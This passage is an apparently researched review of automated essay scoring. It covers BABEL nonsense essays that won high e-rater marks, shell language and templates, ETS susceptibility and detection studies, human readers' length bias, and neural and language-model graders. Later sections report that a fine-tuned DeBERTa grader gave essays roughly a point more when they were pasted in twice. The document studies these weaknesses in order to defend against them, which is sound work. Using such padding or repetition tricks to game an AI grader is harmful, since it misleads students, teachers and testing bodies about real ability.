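- **MY Access!**, Vantage Learning's classroom version of IntelliMetric, gave 5.4 out of 6 to an essay on the keyword "privacy". NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* quotes its claim that "Humankind will always subjugate privateness."
- **E-rater** gave scores between 4 and 6 on GRE practice questions.
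- **LightSide** and **EASE**, an engine developed at MIT for the online course provider edX, also gave high scores, but Perelman does not report the figures.

The "Fair Elections Act" essay also scored 5.4, which put it in the 90th percentile, but Cody does not name the program that scored it. The team could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. Pearson had refused the New York Times in 2012 because, by Perelman's account, he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

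### Longer nonsense on the GRE practice test

Perelman says that ETS would give him further access to e-rater only if it could review his publications and remove any mention of its product, a condition he called censorship. His team instead paid to use Score It Now, a website where anyone could answer GRE practice questions and have e-rater score their answers.

The site accepted up to 1,000 words, about twice what BABEL normally produced. To get longer texts, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random, which gave him texts of up to 999 words (*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, 2020). Pasting the same essay twice would have been simpler, but by then e-rater flagged repeated text.

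He obtained scores for 38 essays, half on the issue task and half on the argument task. Sixteen got a 6, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4. Perelman's website lists the length of each essay, so it is possible to check whether the scores rose with length:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 621 to 896 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
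| 910 to 998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 5.6 |

Essay length and score correlate at 0.74, so length accounts for about 55% of the variance in the scores. Without the five shortest essays, the correlation drops to 0.44. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got a 0 and an advisory that it was too long to score accurately.

The feedback was as favorable as the scores. Perelman received a comment from Score It Now that one of these essays "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

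### What the nonsense essays can show

Perelman's sixteen BABEL examples proved that an essay could get top marks from e-rater without meaning anything. It is much less clear which features of the essays earned the marks. A BABEL essay differs from a weak student's essay in length, vocabulary and grammar, so a score of 6 could reflect any of these or some combination. Separating their effects would require essays that vary these features independently, such as short nonsense in rare words and long nonsense in plain words. The team did not try this.

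The comparison within the 38 essays comes closer to isolating length, because they all came from the same generator and should have had similar vocabulary and grammar. Essays of more than 900 words scored about 1.4 points higher than those of about 500. But Perelman did not assign lengths at random, and the essays answered different questions. Even the short essays averaged 4.2 despite being nonsense, probably in large part because of their long words and correct spelling.

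Perelman describes essay length in words as one of e-rater's major proxies. The version described in 2006 had no word-count feature, so length must have affected scores mainly through organisation and development. Shuffling two essays together doubles the number of paragraphs, which would probably have raised the organisation score, up to its maximum.

As further evidence that length matters, Perelman cites an experiment in which Shermis ran the Gettysburg Address through several early scoring engines. The speech, which has 271 words, received only 2s and 3s. This is weak evidence about length, since a funeral speech differs from a test essay in many other ways.

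BABEL also didn't show that nonsense could get a 6 on the real GRE, where a person read every essay too. By 2020, ETS averaged e-rater's score with the human reader's only if the two closely agreed. Any human reader would have given a BABEL essay a very low mark, so e-rater's 6 would not have counted.

A computer also isn't really a stand-in for a weak student. BABEL understands less than any student, but it draws on far more rare words and never misspells them. ETS had been studying whether a person could do something similar from memory in 30 minutes.

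### Memorised filler and rarer words

Some GRE test takers pad their essays with easily memorised general phrases that sound like analysis and would fit almost any question. ETS calls this shell language. For example, an essay might call an argument weak for treating two things as alike in all respects, then never compare them.

In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (2013), Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues ran a program that detects shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays. They found that the passages it marked as shell largely matched those marked by two scoring experts. In *Threats to Score Meaning in Automated Scoring* (2017), Isaac Bejar, an ETS researcher, reported that some groups of test takers used more shell language than others, and that it was more common on the argument task.

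Bejar and colleagues then tested whether shell language affected human scores. They picked 96 essays on four questions, with equal numbers at three levels of shell language and four levels of score. Two highly experienced readers marked these again without the usual time pressure, on the assumption that unhurried readers would not be misled by the filler. Their marks agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.82, and specialists settled the differences. The original scores were somewhat lenient overall, but the researchers found no evidence that shell language had raised them.

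That is reassuring about the human readers, although a sample of 96 essays could easily miss a small effect. It is little evidence of how e-rater scored filler. Bejar describes two ways filler could distort automated scores. If readers had rewarded filler in the essays used to fit the program, the program would reward it too and would underrate students who didn't use it. If those essays contained no filler, the program could still overrate later essays that did, because filler makes an essay longer and several features rise with length. The result for human readers is evidence against the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second.

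ETS tested vocabulary more directly in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014). The researchers took real GRE essays on eight questions and used a computer to replace up to 5% of the words in each with longer, rarer synonyms. This simulated a student who writes an essay as usual, then spends a few minutes swapping in words from a memorised list. Each simulated student had a different list, drawn from a pool of 701 words, and 25 words were enough for a 500-word essay. The number of words in each essay stayed the same, which separates vocabulary from length in a way that BABEL does not.

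The strategy mostly failed. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Low-scoring essays had a 10% to 15% chance of gaining a point or more, while some high-scoring essays had an almost 30% chance of losing one. Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. He is right that the study does not show what happens when rare words fill every sentence, as they do in BABEL's essays. But 25 words may be about as many as a weak student could manage, and the likely effect matters more to students than the largest possible one.

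### Measuring susceptibility before a test begins

Each of these studies examined one trick on one program. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general method that a testing programme could use before it puts an engine into service. The method takes a set of ordinary answers, alters each one in a way that adds no content, and scores both versions. The average change is the engine's susceptibility to that trick:

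$$\text{score lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[S(t(R_i)) - S(R_i)\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the *N* original answers, $t(R_i)$ is the same answer after the alteration, and $S$ is the engine's score.

For the ten invented essays, score lift reveals the problem that kappa did not. Pasting a second copy below each essay would raise the length-only grader's marks by an average of 1.6 points. The second person, who noticed the pasted copy, would have a score lift of zero or less.

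Higgins and Heilman tried the method on three open-source engines that had done well in a later ASAP contest on short answers. The ETS patent *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) reports some of the results. Repeating each answer two extra times raised one engine's scores by 0.18 points on average and had less effect on the other two. Adding random words from the question raised scores on all three. Combinations of tactics raised scores far more. On four of the ten questions, the most effective mixture of repetition, words from the question and academic vocabulary raised the weakest engine's scores by more than a point.

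So tripling the length of an answer gained little by itself, even on the most vulnerable engine. But these were short answers marked for content, and an essay engine might respond differently. Higgins and Heilman also could not predict an engine's susceptibility from its design alone, which is a good reason to test each engine. Walsh and Ivan (2026) found in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that duplicated text lowered the scores from a system built on a language model.

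The patent suggests flagging answers more than four standard deviations longer than average, or giving them a low score. This would catch only extreme padding. On the SAT essay, which averaged 290 words with a standard deviation of about 82, the limit would have been 618 words, so a student could have submitted two copies of an average essay without exceeding it.

### How ETS detected BABEL

Cahill and colleagues set out to find BABEL essays specifically. They picked 100 essay questions from five writing tasks: two from a graduate admission test, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English for non-native speakers. They had BABEL write at least 1,000 essays for each question, for a total of more than 100,000.

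The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5 and attached an advisory to none. A 2016 version, with new features for grammaticality and coherence, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks. The newer version made little difference on the teachers' test and none on the English task that asks for a comparison of two sources. Perelman notes that nearly every BABEL essay still got a 5 on that task.

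For comparison, the researchers collected about 97,000 essays that students had written in good faith on the same questions, choosing them so that e-rater's scores were similar in both groups. They measured how far the two groups differed on each e-rater feature using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This statistic compares the share of each group that falls below a given value of the feature, and equals the largest difference found at any value. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

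| Feature | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 on every task |
| Grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Organisation | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Spelling and other mechanics | 0.21–0.37 |

The table shows how the same features could earn an essay a high score and also make it easy to detect. E-rater added up weighted features, so an essay got more credit for using rarer words than any student would. A different kind of program can learn that no student writes this way and use those same words to detect the essay.

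Cahill and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. They trained it on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest. It flagged all 21,851 BABEL essays in the test set and none of the 19,409 good-faith essays.

The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because BABEL reuses the same frames and the same sort of vocabulary, and the training and test essays answered the same questions. The false-alarm rate is more informative. The researchers ran the detector on 434,656 other essays from real tests, and their counts for each task add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, which is the count for just one of the English tasks.) Human readers had given one of the 90 a 2 and the rest the lowest mark or no mark.

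One flagged essay refers to the "perusing" section of the test, evidently meaning the reading section. The student appears to have replaced ordinary words with fancier ones, so the detector may occasionally flag a real student who is using a version of BABEL's strategy.

The features in the table that only weakly separated the two groups are more relevant to padding. BABEL essays overlapped considerably with good-faith essays on organisation and development, the features most closely tied to length, partly because the researchers had matched the groups by score. The detector could succeed on vocabulary alone, and a student who padded an essay with everyday words would probably not trigger it.

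Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test for nonsense, which measures how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. They represented each word as a vector and averaged the cosine between every pair of content words. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, and students' essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four of the tasks but overlapped considerably on the task of comparing two sources. The measure might detect nonsense written in plain words, but it would not detect repetition, because a second copy of an essay contains the same words as the first.

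ETS planned to add the detector to e-rater as an advisory. On a high-stakes test, the advisory would send the essay to another human reader, and on a practice site with no human readers, it could result in a score of 0. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023, with Cahill, Chodorow and Flor as inventors.

### Whether the detector solved a problem

Perelman calls the detector a solution in search of a problem. He built BABEL for research, and nobody could use it in an exam room, so he thinks the detector solves only ETS's bad publicity. The detector would almost certainly miss students who used BABEL's strategies themselves by padding their essays and memorising long, rare words. E-rater also still gave the gibberish moderate to high scores, so adding a flag had not fixed the scoring.

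Cahill and colleagues concede that a student is unlikely to produce such text in a test, and that an essay with some nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to detect. In their defence, they argue that scoring software improves step by step, as developers repair the weaknesses critics find and meanwhile work on features that capture more of what good writing involves. This fairly describes how e-rater developed after 2001, but it leaves the software vulnerable to anyone who finds a new trick and keeps it secret.

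Bejar proposed keeping human readers. They would notice crude tricks that the software missed, and the GRE already had this protection because it compared human and automated scores. He acknowledged that having a person read every essay gives up much of the saving that makes automated scoring attractive.

Perelman's better evidence that students can exploit e-rater comes from ETS. On the GRE issue task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. The ETS researchers who reported this in 2012 suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise large chunks of text, which e-rater would score well but readers would recognise as slightly off topic. They did not test this explanation. Perelman offers the alternative that e-rater may have missed mistakes that readers penalised, since it fails to detect more than half of all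 errors with "a" and "the".

There is stronger evidence from another test that students do this. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe how people taking the Pearson Test of English memorise templates from websites and social media. One template praises an unnamed proposal for more than 200 words and has four blanks for the topic. It is a longer form of shell language, and a student can learn it without using BABEL.

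Pearson built a detector that compares each answer with a list of known templates. In a trial, it caught 32 of 55 heavily templated answers and flagged none of the other 51 answers. In real use, the detection rate jumped with each new release, then declined as test takers switched to templates that were not on the list. Human readers often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw it and recognised it only after reading nearly the same words several times.

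## Whether length is evidence of good writing or a source of error

Students who memorise templates hope that extra words will raise their marks even if the words add nothing. Whether this works on human readers depends on why those readers give longer essays higher marks.

### Two explanations

Fleckenstein and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why longer essays score higher. The "appropriate heuristic" assumption is that length is a fair sign of quality. Students who write fluently and develop their ideas use more words, and readers reward the fluency and the ideas. The College Board defended the SAT essay on these grounds. The "judgment bias" assumption is that readers reward length itself, at least in part, whether or not the extra words add anything.

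A simple model makes the difference exact:

$$y = bQ + cL + e$$

Here $y$ is the mark, $Q$ is the quality of the essay, $L$ is its length and $e$ is the reader's random error. If $y$, $Q$ and $L$ are all in standard deviations, and quality and length correlate at $\rho$, then marks and length correlate at

$$r = b\rho + c$$

If length is only a fair sign of good writing, *c* is zero and the whole correlation comes from $b\rho$. If readers reward length itself, *c* is above zero. Both terms can contribute to the correlation. Suppose *b* is 0.8. A correlation of 0.6 could then mean that $\rho$ is 0.75 and *c* is zero, or that $\rho$ is 0.25 and *c* is 0.4. Collecting more essays can't show which explanation is right, because *r* is 0.6 in both cases.

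Researchers could settle the question by changing an essay's length without changing its content. If *c* is zero, padding will not change the mark, or will lower it if the reader counts wordiness as a fault. If *c* is above zero, padding will raise the mark unless the reader's dislike of wordiness outweighs the reward for length.

Adding real content raises quality and length together, so it can't separate the two explanations. In a 2016 experiment by Crossley and McNamara, writers spent 15 minutes adding at least two paragraphs to their own drafts, and their ratings improved, as both explanations predict. An older experiment by Graham and others came closer to changing quality alone. Pupils who had to add three pieces of information to a story produced texts that were better, but not longer, than those of pupils who were only trying to improve theirs. Readers therefore respond to content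 when length stays the same, but *c* is still unknown.

Pander Maat, De Glopper and colleagues (2023) review both experiments in *Fleshing out your text*. They think it implausible that readers judge essays just by looking at their length, and they wanted to know which kinds of extra text go with higher ratings. They studied 853 texts by Dutch students aged 12 to 15, who wrote a letter telling a Swedish girl what is typically Dutch and an opinion piece on why their school should renovate the canteen and not the gym. Coders distinguished breadth (the number of topics or main arguments) from depth (the number of words used to discuss the topics or support the main arguments).

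Depth predicted the ratings best. With the other features held constant, one more standard deviation of depth was associated with a rating about half a standard deviation higher in both tasks. Breadth predicted higher ratings for the opinion pieces and slightly lower ratings for the letters.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that length is a fair sign of good writing. In the letters, the depth measure counted every word on a topic, which was 81% of the average text, so it barely differed from length. The words that introduced or concluded a letter are more informative. Ten more of them were associated with a rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.07 for ten more words on the topics. Readers who rewarded length alone would have valued all these words equally.

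The strength of the relation also varies between sets of essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation between human marks and length of 0.71 on the ASAP 2.0 essays but only 0.18 on the ELLIPSE essays. The paper attributes the high figure to a human tendency to conflate length with quality, but a correlation cannot show this, and a fixed preference for length would be unlikely to almost disappear on ELLIPSE. The two sets also use different rubrics, but scoring traits separately doesn't always weaken the link, since Lee and colleagues found that trait scores followed length closely on the TOEFL.

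### Length and proficiency in 2,389 essays

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to measure students' ability separately from their essays. In 2016 and 2017, students in their last years of school in Germany and Switzerland had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question on whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. ETS readers scored the 2,389 essays from 0 to 5. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening test scores, and answers to a questionnaire on how good they felt at writing in English into one measure of English proficiency.

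They reasoned that if length is a fair sign, it should be closely related to proficiency and add little to it as a predictor of scores. In fact, length correlated with proficiency at only 0.36, and it added a lot:

| Predictors, along with country, sex, cognitive ability and time of year | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Proficiency | 38% |
| Length | 40% |
| Proficiency and length | 62% |

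This does not prove bias, because the proficiency measure did not include a writing test. The rubric rewarded organisation, well-developed ideas and specific examples. A student can understand English very well and still be slow to think of arguments or bad at putting them in order. If students who are better at developing and organising ideas write more, length will improve the prediction even when readers reward only quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies measure how well students write in their first language.

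If longer essays scored higher only because they were better written, the link between length and quality would still have to be very strong. The two readers' kappa was 0.67, which implies that random error made up about 20% of the variance in their averaged scores. Proficiency and the control variables explained 38%, and length explained 24 of the remaining 42 percentage points. If readers did not reward length itself, then among students of equal measured proficiency, length would have to correlate at about 0.76 with whatever else the readers valued. Such a strong correlation is possible in a short test, where a student who happens to have a lot to say about teachers will probably write both more and better.

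### Trainee teachers and matched essays

In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose essays so that length and expert score were unrelated. They started with essays that both ETS readers had given the same score (2, 3 or 4) and divided them into short (up to 261 words), medium, and long (319 words or more). They picked five essays from each of the nine combinations of score and length.

Eighty-four trainee English teachers, who had never rated essays of this kind, each scored nine of the 45 essays, one from each combination. They used the same rubric as the ETS readers. A trainee who gave the longer essays higher marks would apparently be rewarding length, because the experts had found them no better. The trainees did the opposite:

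| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

Most of the difference came from the weak essays, where short ones scored 0.84 points higher than long ones. At the other two levels, the gap was about 0.2 points.

It would be natural to conclude that the trainees disliked length, but the experts' scores may already have contained a reward for it. Suppose the experts add half a point to every long essay and take half a point off every short one. Three essays that they all scored 3 will then differ in quality, and readers with different attitudes to length will mark them as follows:

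| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quality without the experts' adjustment | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mark from a trainee who ignores length | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mark from a trainee who adjusts half as much as the experts | 3.25 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Mark from a trainee who adjusts as much as the experts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the experts reward length, a trainee who ignores it appears to penalise it, and so does one who rewards it half as much as the experts do. A trainee appears unbiased only if they have exactly the same bias as the experts. The experiment therefore measures how much more the experts rewarded length than the trainees did. In the real data, the difference between short and long essays was 0.41 points. This could mean that the experts rewarded length by that much while the trainees ignored it, or that the experts ignored it while the trainees penalised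 it.

Random error in the expert scores would have had the opposite effect. Only 22 of the 350 essays with a score of 4 were short. Because good short essays are rare, a short essay with a 4 is more likely than a long one to have received that score through random error. Unbiased trainees should therefore have scored the long essays slightly higher than the short ones, so the real difference between experts and trainees may be somewhat larger than 0.41.

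The example does not explain why the gap was so much wider among weak essays, since a constant adjustment would produce the same gap at every score. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many teachers see writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a long weak essay has more mistakes than a short one. The choice of essays could also explain the wider gap, because only 15 of the 195 essays with a score of 2 were long, and the five that the trainees read may have been unusual in other ways.

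Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that trainees were less biased than highly trained experts, so they treat the experts' reward for length as at least partly appropriate and think trainees would benefit from learning it. They point out that the ETS readers knew what a 30-minute essay looks like, whereas German teachers usually give students closer to 90 minutes. This is a fair point about the trainees, but Fleckenstein and colleagues are assuming that training makes readers less biased about length.

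### Experienced readers and teachers

*A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) tested how much raters' experience matters. Attali recruited 48 people through an online marketplace for small jobs and trained them for about half an hour by having them score 20 essays from a college-level test and showing them the correct score after each one. Eighteen were accurate enough to continue, and 14 of them finished scoring another 100 essays, which 16 experienced readers had also scored.

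The experienced readers' scores correlated more strongly with length than the new readers' scores. If that was because they had learned to use length as evidence of ability, their scores should also have been better at predicting how the same students did elsewhere. But Attali found no significant difference in how well the two groups' scores predicted the students' marks on another essay or their reading and verbal reasoning results. With so few readers, he could have missed a small advantage.

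The experienced readers came closer to the essays' "true" scores, with a median correlation of 0.88 against 0.77. But those true scores were the average of the experienced readers' own marks, so any preference for length they shared would also have raised this correlation.

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison by Khaled Barkaoui, on essays by learners of English, in which experienced readers' scores were also linked slightly more strongly to length than those of less experienced readers. The two comparisons undermine the argument that the experts must have been less biased than the trainees because they had more training, though neither shows that experience creates a bias.

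There is less evidence on teachers' grades. Fleckenstein and colleagues found only two studies, both German, of how length affects teachers' overall judgements. Birkel and Birkel (2002) compared long, medium and short texts with many or few spelling errors, and Osnes (1995) examined length and handwriting. Longer texts got higher grades in both studies, so the trainees' apparent preference for short essays may not be typical of teachers. If the longer texts also said more, however, their higher grades could reflect either better writing or a bias towards length.

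A study by Pohlmann-Rother and others of first-graders' writing gives some support to the view that length is evidence of good writing. Length correlated at 0.62 with the overall mark and also with the mark for content, but at only 0.09 with the mark for grammar and spelling. Markers who were simply impressed by long texts would probably have given them higher marks for grammar and spelling too, although markers have less discretion over spelling than over content.

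### The same text with more words

Kobrin and colleagues had called for an experiment with essays that differed only in length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest equivalent since 2020, though it used peer reviews instead of essays. The researchers took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and wrote a padded version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the reviewed paper's abstract, restated the headings as sentences and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

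The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper or seen its reviews, to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. A padded review had a 64% chance of getting a higher rating than its original got from a different evaluator, counting ties as half.

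Goldberg and colleagues also asked for ratings of specific qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised ratings of how fully the review covered what it should by 0.83 points, the largest effect, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. It raised ratings of how well the reviewer understood the paper by only 0.25 points.

This is direct evidence that expert readers can reward length itself, but the effect seems limited. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a 64% chance corresponds to a gain of about half a standard deviation for a text nearly three times as long. On the SAT, an essay only 28% longer than average typically scored 0.62 standard deviations above average. If essay readers respond to padding as these reviewers did, most of the relation between length and score on the SAT must have come from something other than readers rewarding length itself.

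That comparison is rough. The evaluators had no training with a marking rubric, and they knew they were in a study and that their ratings had no consequences. The padding was fairly crude, and a subtler writer might have gained more. Essay readers may also be harder to impress. When ETS had GRE essays containing stock phrases re-marked, it found no sign that the phrases had raised the original human scores.

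Length can still be a fair sign of quality in peer reviews. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer reviews tended to be cited more, perhaps because thorough reviewers help improve the papers. The sample came from a website that publishes reviews only under certain conditions, so it may not represent reviews in general. The finding is consistent with the experiment, because reviewers who have more to say write longer reviews, and readers also give some credit for length that adds nothing.

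Nikmard and Tavassoli (2023) concluded in *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes* that raters need not worry about essay length. They had 12 learners of English write essays with targets of 200, 250 and 300 words. Three raters explained their scores aloud, and their reasoning was similar for all three targets. However, the essays with different targets were on different topics, so the study didn't test what happens when the same content takes up more words. Twelve writers would also be too few to detect a modest effect.

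Older experiments changed how long an essay looked without changing its words. Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992), in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay*, compared handwritten and word-processed versions of the same essays. They expected the handwritten versions to score lower, but those versions scored higher. One hypothesis was that typed essays look shorter. Russell and Tao followed up this work in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004), and in a further experiment they showed raters the same responses in four formats. Handwritten responses again scored significantly higher, until the raters had extra training on what caused the difference.

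Apparent length is only one possible cause, because mistakes are also easier to see in print. The experiments do show that something outside the text can raise a mark, and that training aimed at a specific bias can remove that bias. The readers in Attali's and Barkaoui's studies had general scoring experience, which may not correct a preference that their colleagues share.

### What software learns from fair readers

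Software can reward padding even if human readers never do. Suppose *c* is zero, so readers respond only to quality. A program that can measure length but not quality will still give length a weight of $b\rho$, because that weight best predicts the readers' marks. With the SAT figures, 82 words of filler would raise a length-only prediction by about one point out of 12, although the readers whose marks the program was trained on would add nothing for them. A program that also measures some aspects of quality will usually need a smaller weight on length, but the weight will reach zero only if its other features capture all the information about quality that length provides.

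Length is fair evidence of good writing only while students write more because they have more to say. If they start padding their essays to raise their scores, an automated scoring program still gives length the weight it learned from essays that weren't padded.

Which explanation is right matters most for deciding how to repair the software. If readers are fair, a developer can have people mark padded essays and add them to the training data, and the program will learn from the low marks that extra words don't always earn credit. If readers themselves reward length, they will also mark the padded essays too high, and the developer will need a different standard, such as giving a padded essay the same mark as its original.

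*Polyrating* (2024), a system that rates language models by which answers judges prefer, estimates that length raises a model's rating by 41 points with human judges and 48 with AI judges. Repetition lowers the rating by 4 points with human judges but raises it by 9 with AI judges. Human judgements could therefore help to correct AI judges' preference for repetition, but would do much less to correct their preference for length.

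## Neural networks and language models as essay graders, 2016 to 2026

The developers of PEG and e-rater chose every feature their programs measured, so they could decide whether to count words. A neural network instead learns its features from the text of the essays, as training adjusts its internal weights to bring its output as close as possible to the readers' marks. If longer essays have higher marks in the training data, any internal signal that rises with length will improve the predictions, so the network can learn to use length without being programmed to measure it.

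Since 2023, researchers have also had language models mark essays without this training. The way a grader gets its standards affects how length can enter its marks:

- A fine-tuned grader is a network, usually one that has already learned from large amounts of general text, that a developer trains further on marked essays. If readers' marks rise with length, for whatever reason, it can learn the relation directly.
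- A prompted grader is a language model that receives a rubric and an essay and returns a mark. Any preference for length has to come from its general training or from the instructions.
- A hybrid grader uses a prompted model to rate particular qualities of the text, then combines the ratings in a regression fitted to readers' marks. Length can matter only through those qualities and their weights.

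### A length signal inside the network

In 2016 Taghipour and Ng published a network that reached an average kappa of 0.761 on the essays from the 2012 contest, compared with 0.705 for a regression on hand-designed features. More elaborate networks over the next two years raised the average only to 0.764. Jeon and Strube, who compiled these figures, suspected that the networks performed well partly because length and marks were strongly correlated in the contest data.

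They tested this by changing one step in a simple recurrent network. Such a network reads an essay one word at a time and produces a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_t$, after each word. To get a single description of the whole essay, Taghipour and Ng had averaged these lists over the essay's $T$ words:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t$$

Averaging ought to remove most of the effect of length. Jeon and Strube divided by $\bar{T}$, the average length of all essays on that question, instead of by the essay's own length:

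$$\mathbf{v}' = \frac{1}{\bar{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t = \frac{T}{\bar{T}}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The new description is the old one multiplied by the essay's length relative to the average for that question. If the average is 300 words, the numbers describing a 600-word essay double and those describing a 150-word essay halve. This adds no information about the writing except its length.

They tested both versions on the contest essays and on TOEFL essays, which readers had sorted into three levels. They repeated the comparison with XLNet, a language model already trained on general text.

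| Network | Contest essays, average kappa | TOEFL essays given the right level |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, divided by actual length | 0.736 | 64.2% |
| Recurrent, divided by average length | 0.766 | 64.0% |
| XLNet, divided by actual length | 0.766 | 71.9% |
| XLNet, divided by average length | 0.767 | 71.8% |

On the contest essays, the length trick brought a simple network level with the best earlier neural ones, though a non-neural program that compared strings of characters still did better, at 0.785. On the TOEFL essays, the trick made no difference. Jeon and Strube attribute this difference to length's stronger correlation with marks in the contest data (0.70) than in the TOEFL data (0.59), which lets a network gain more from length.

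This neatly shows that length can produce a good kappa, but the paper's explanation does not fit the details very well. About 70% of the improvement came from set 8, where kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.71, and set 8 has the weakest correlation between length and marks in the contest. The average gain on the other seven sets was only 0.01. Something else about set 8, such as its unusually long essays or its 60-point scale, may explain why plain averaging failed there. A correlation of 0.59 is also substantial, so length should have helped on the TOEFL too, unless the network had already picked it up or the essays varied too little in length for it to help.

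The XLNet results are similarly ambiguous. Jeon and Strube take them as support for the idea that language models learn real linguistic features from general text and so rely less on length. But the trick would also add nothing if XLNet's outputs already reflected essay length.

As a remedy, Jeon and Strube gave the networks a measure of content that compares the word frequencies in an essay with those in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays on the same question. This raised kappa on the contest essays to 0.772 for the recurrent network and 0.786 for XLNet. Like e-rater's content vectors, however, the measure would not change if the essay's full text were repeated.

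### Repeating an essay for a fine-tuned grader

Jeon and Strube altered the network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025), who both work for ETS, altered the essays instead. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers but does not write, on 15,528 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, which readers had scored from 1 to 6. On another 10,356 essays from the same collection, its kappa with the readers was 0.87, a much closer match than any engine achieved in 2012, although those engines scored different essays.

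They then altered every test essay in several ways and scored it again. The average change in score is called the score lift, a measure Higgins and Heilman proposed in 2014.

| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
| Three sentences of impressive-sounding filler added | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
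| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays added | −0.13 |
| Blocks of text put in random order | −0.06 |
| Words put in random order | −2.10 |

Pasting in a second copy of the essay raised the rounded score by at least one point for nearly 80% of essays. With two extra copies, about half of the essays gained one point and 40% gained two. Very few essays lost points.

The results for scrambled text help explain why. Putting the words in random order sharply lowered the scores, so the grader was not simply counting words. But rearranging whole blocks of text barely changed them, which suggests that the grader made little use of how an essay develops from one paragraph to the next. Such a grader would have no obvious way to detect that an essay has ended and started again.

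The gain also depended on how good the essay was:

| Readers' score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when repeated once | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Change when repeated twice | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |

Essays that already had a 6 had little room to rise. For essays with a 2 or a 3, the gains were close to logarithmic. If the score rises with the logarithm of length, tripling an essay should raise its score log 3 / log 2, or 1.58, times as much as doubling it. That predicts gains of 1.44 and 1.57 from two extra copies, and the actual gains were 1.42 and 1.49. Two points are too few to establish a curve, but a network would behave this way if it had learned from ordinary essays that scores rise with length and gradually level off.

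Ravindran and Choi conclude that fancy language inflates the grader's scores much less than length does. The experiment does not quite support that comparison, because the filler was only 26 words long. If doubling a 400-word essay adds 0.93 points, 26 words would add only 0.06 points at the same rate, which a slight penalty for irrelevance could easily cancel. The result does show that adding a few grand sentences doesn't raise the score. It provides much less evidence about templates like those people memorise for the Pearson Test of English, which can run to more than 200 words.

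Repetition was also the most effective strategy against e-rater in 2001. Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that simple software can detect exact duplication before an essay reaches the grader, but such a check would miss slightly reworded copies. They did not try reworded copies and tested only one model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.93-point gain would remain with rewording or a different model. Readers could not have detected the problem from the kappa of 0.87 alone.

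### How well prompted graders match readers

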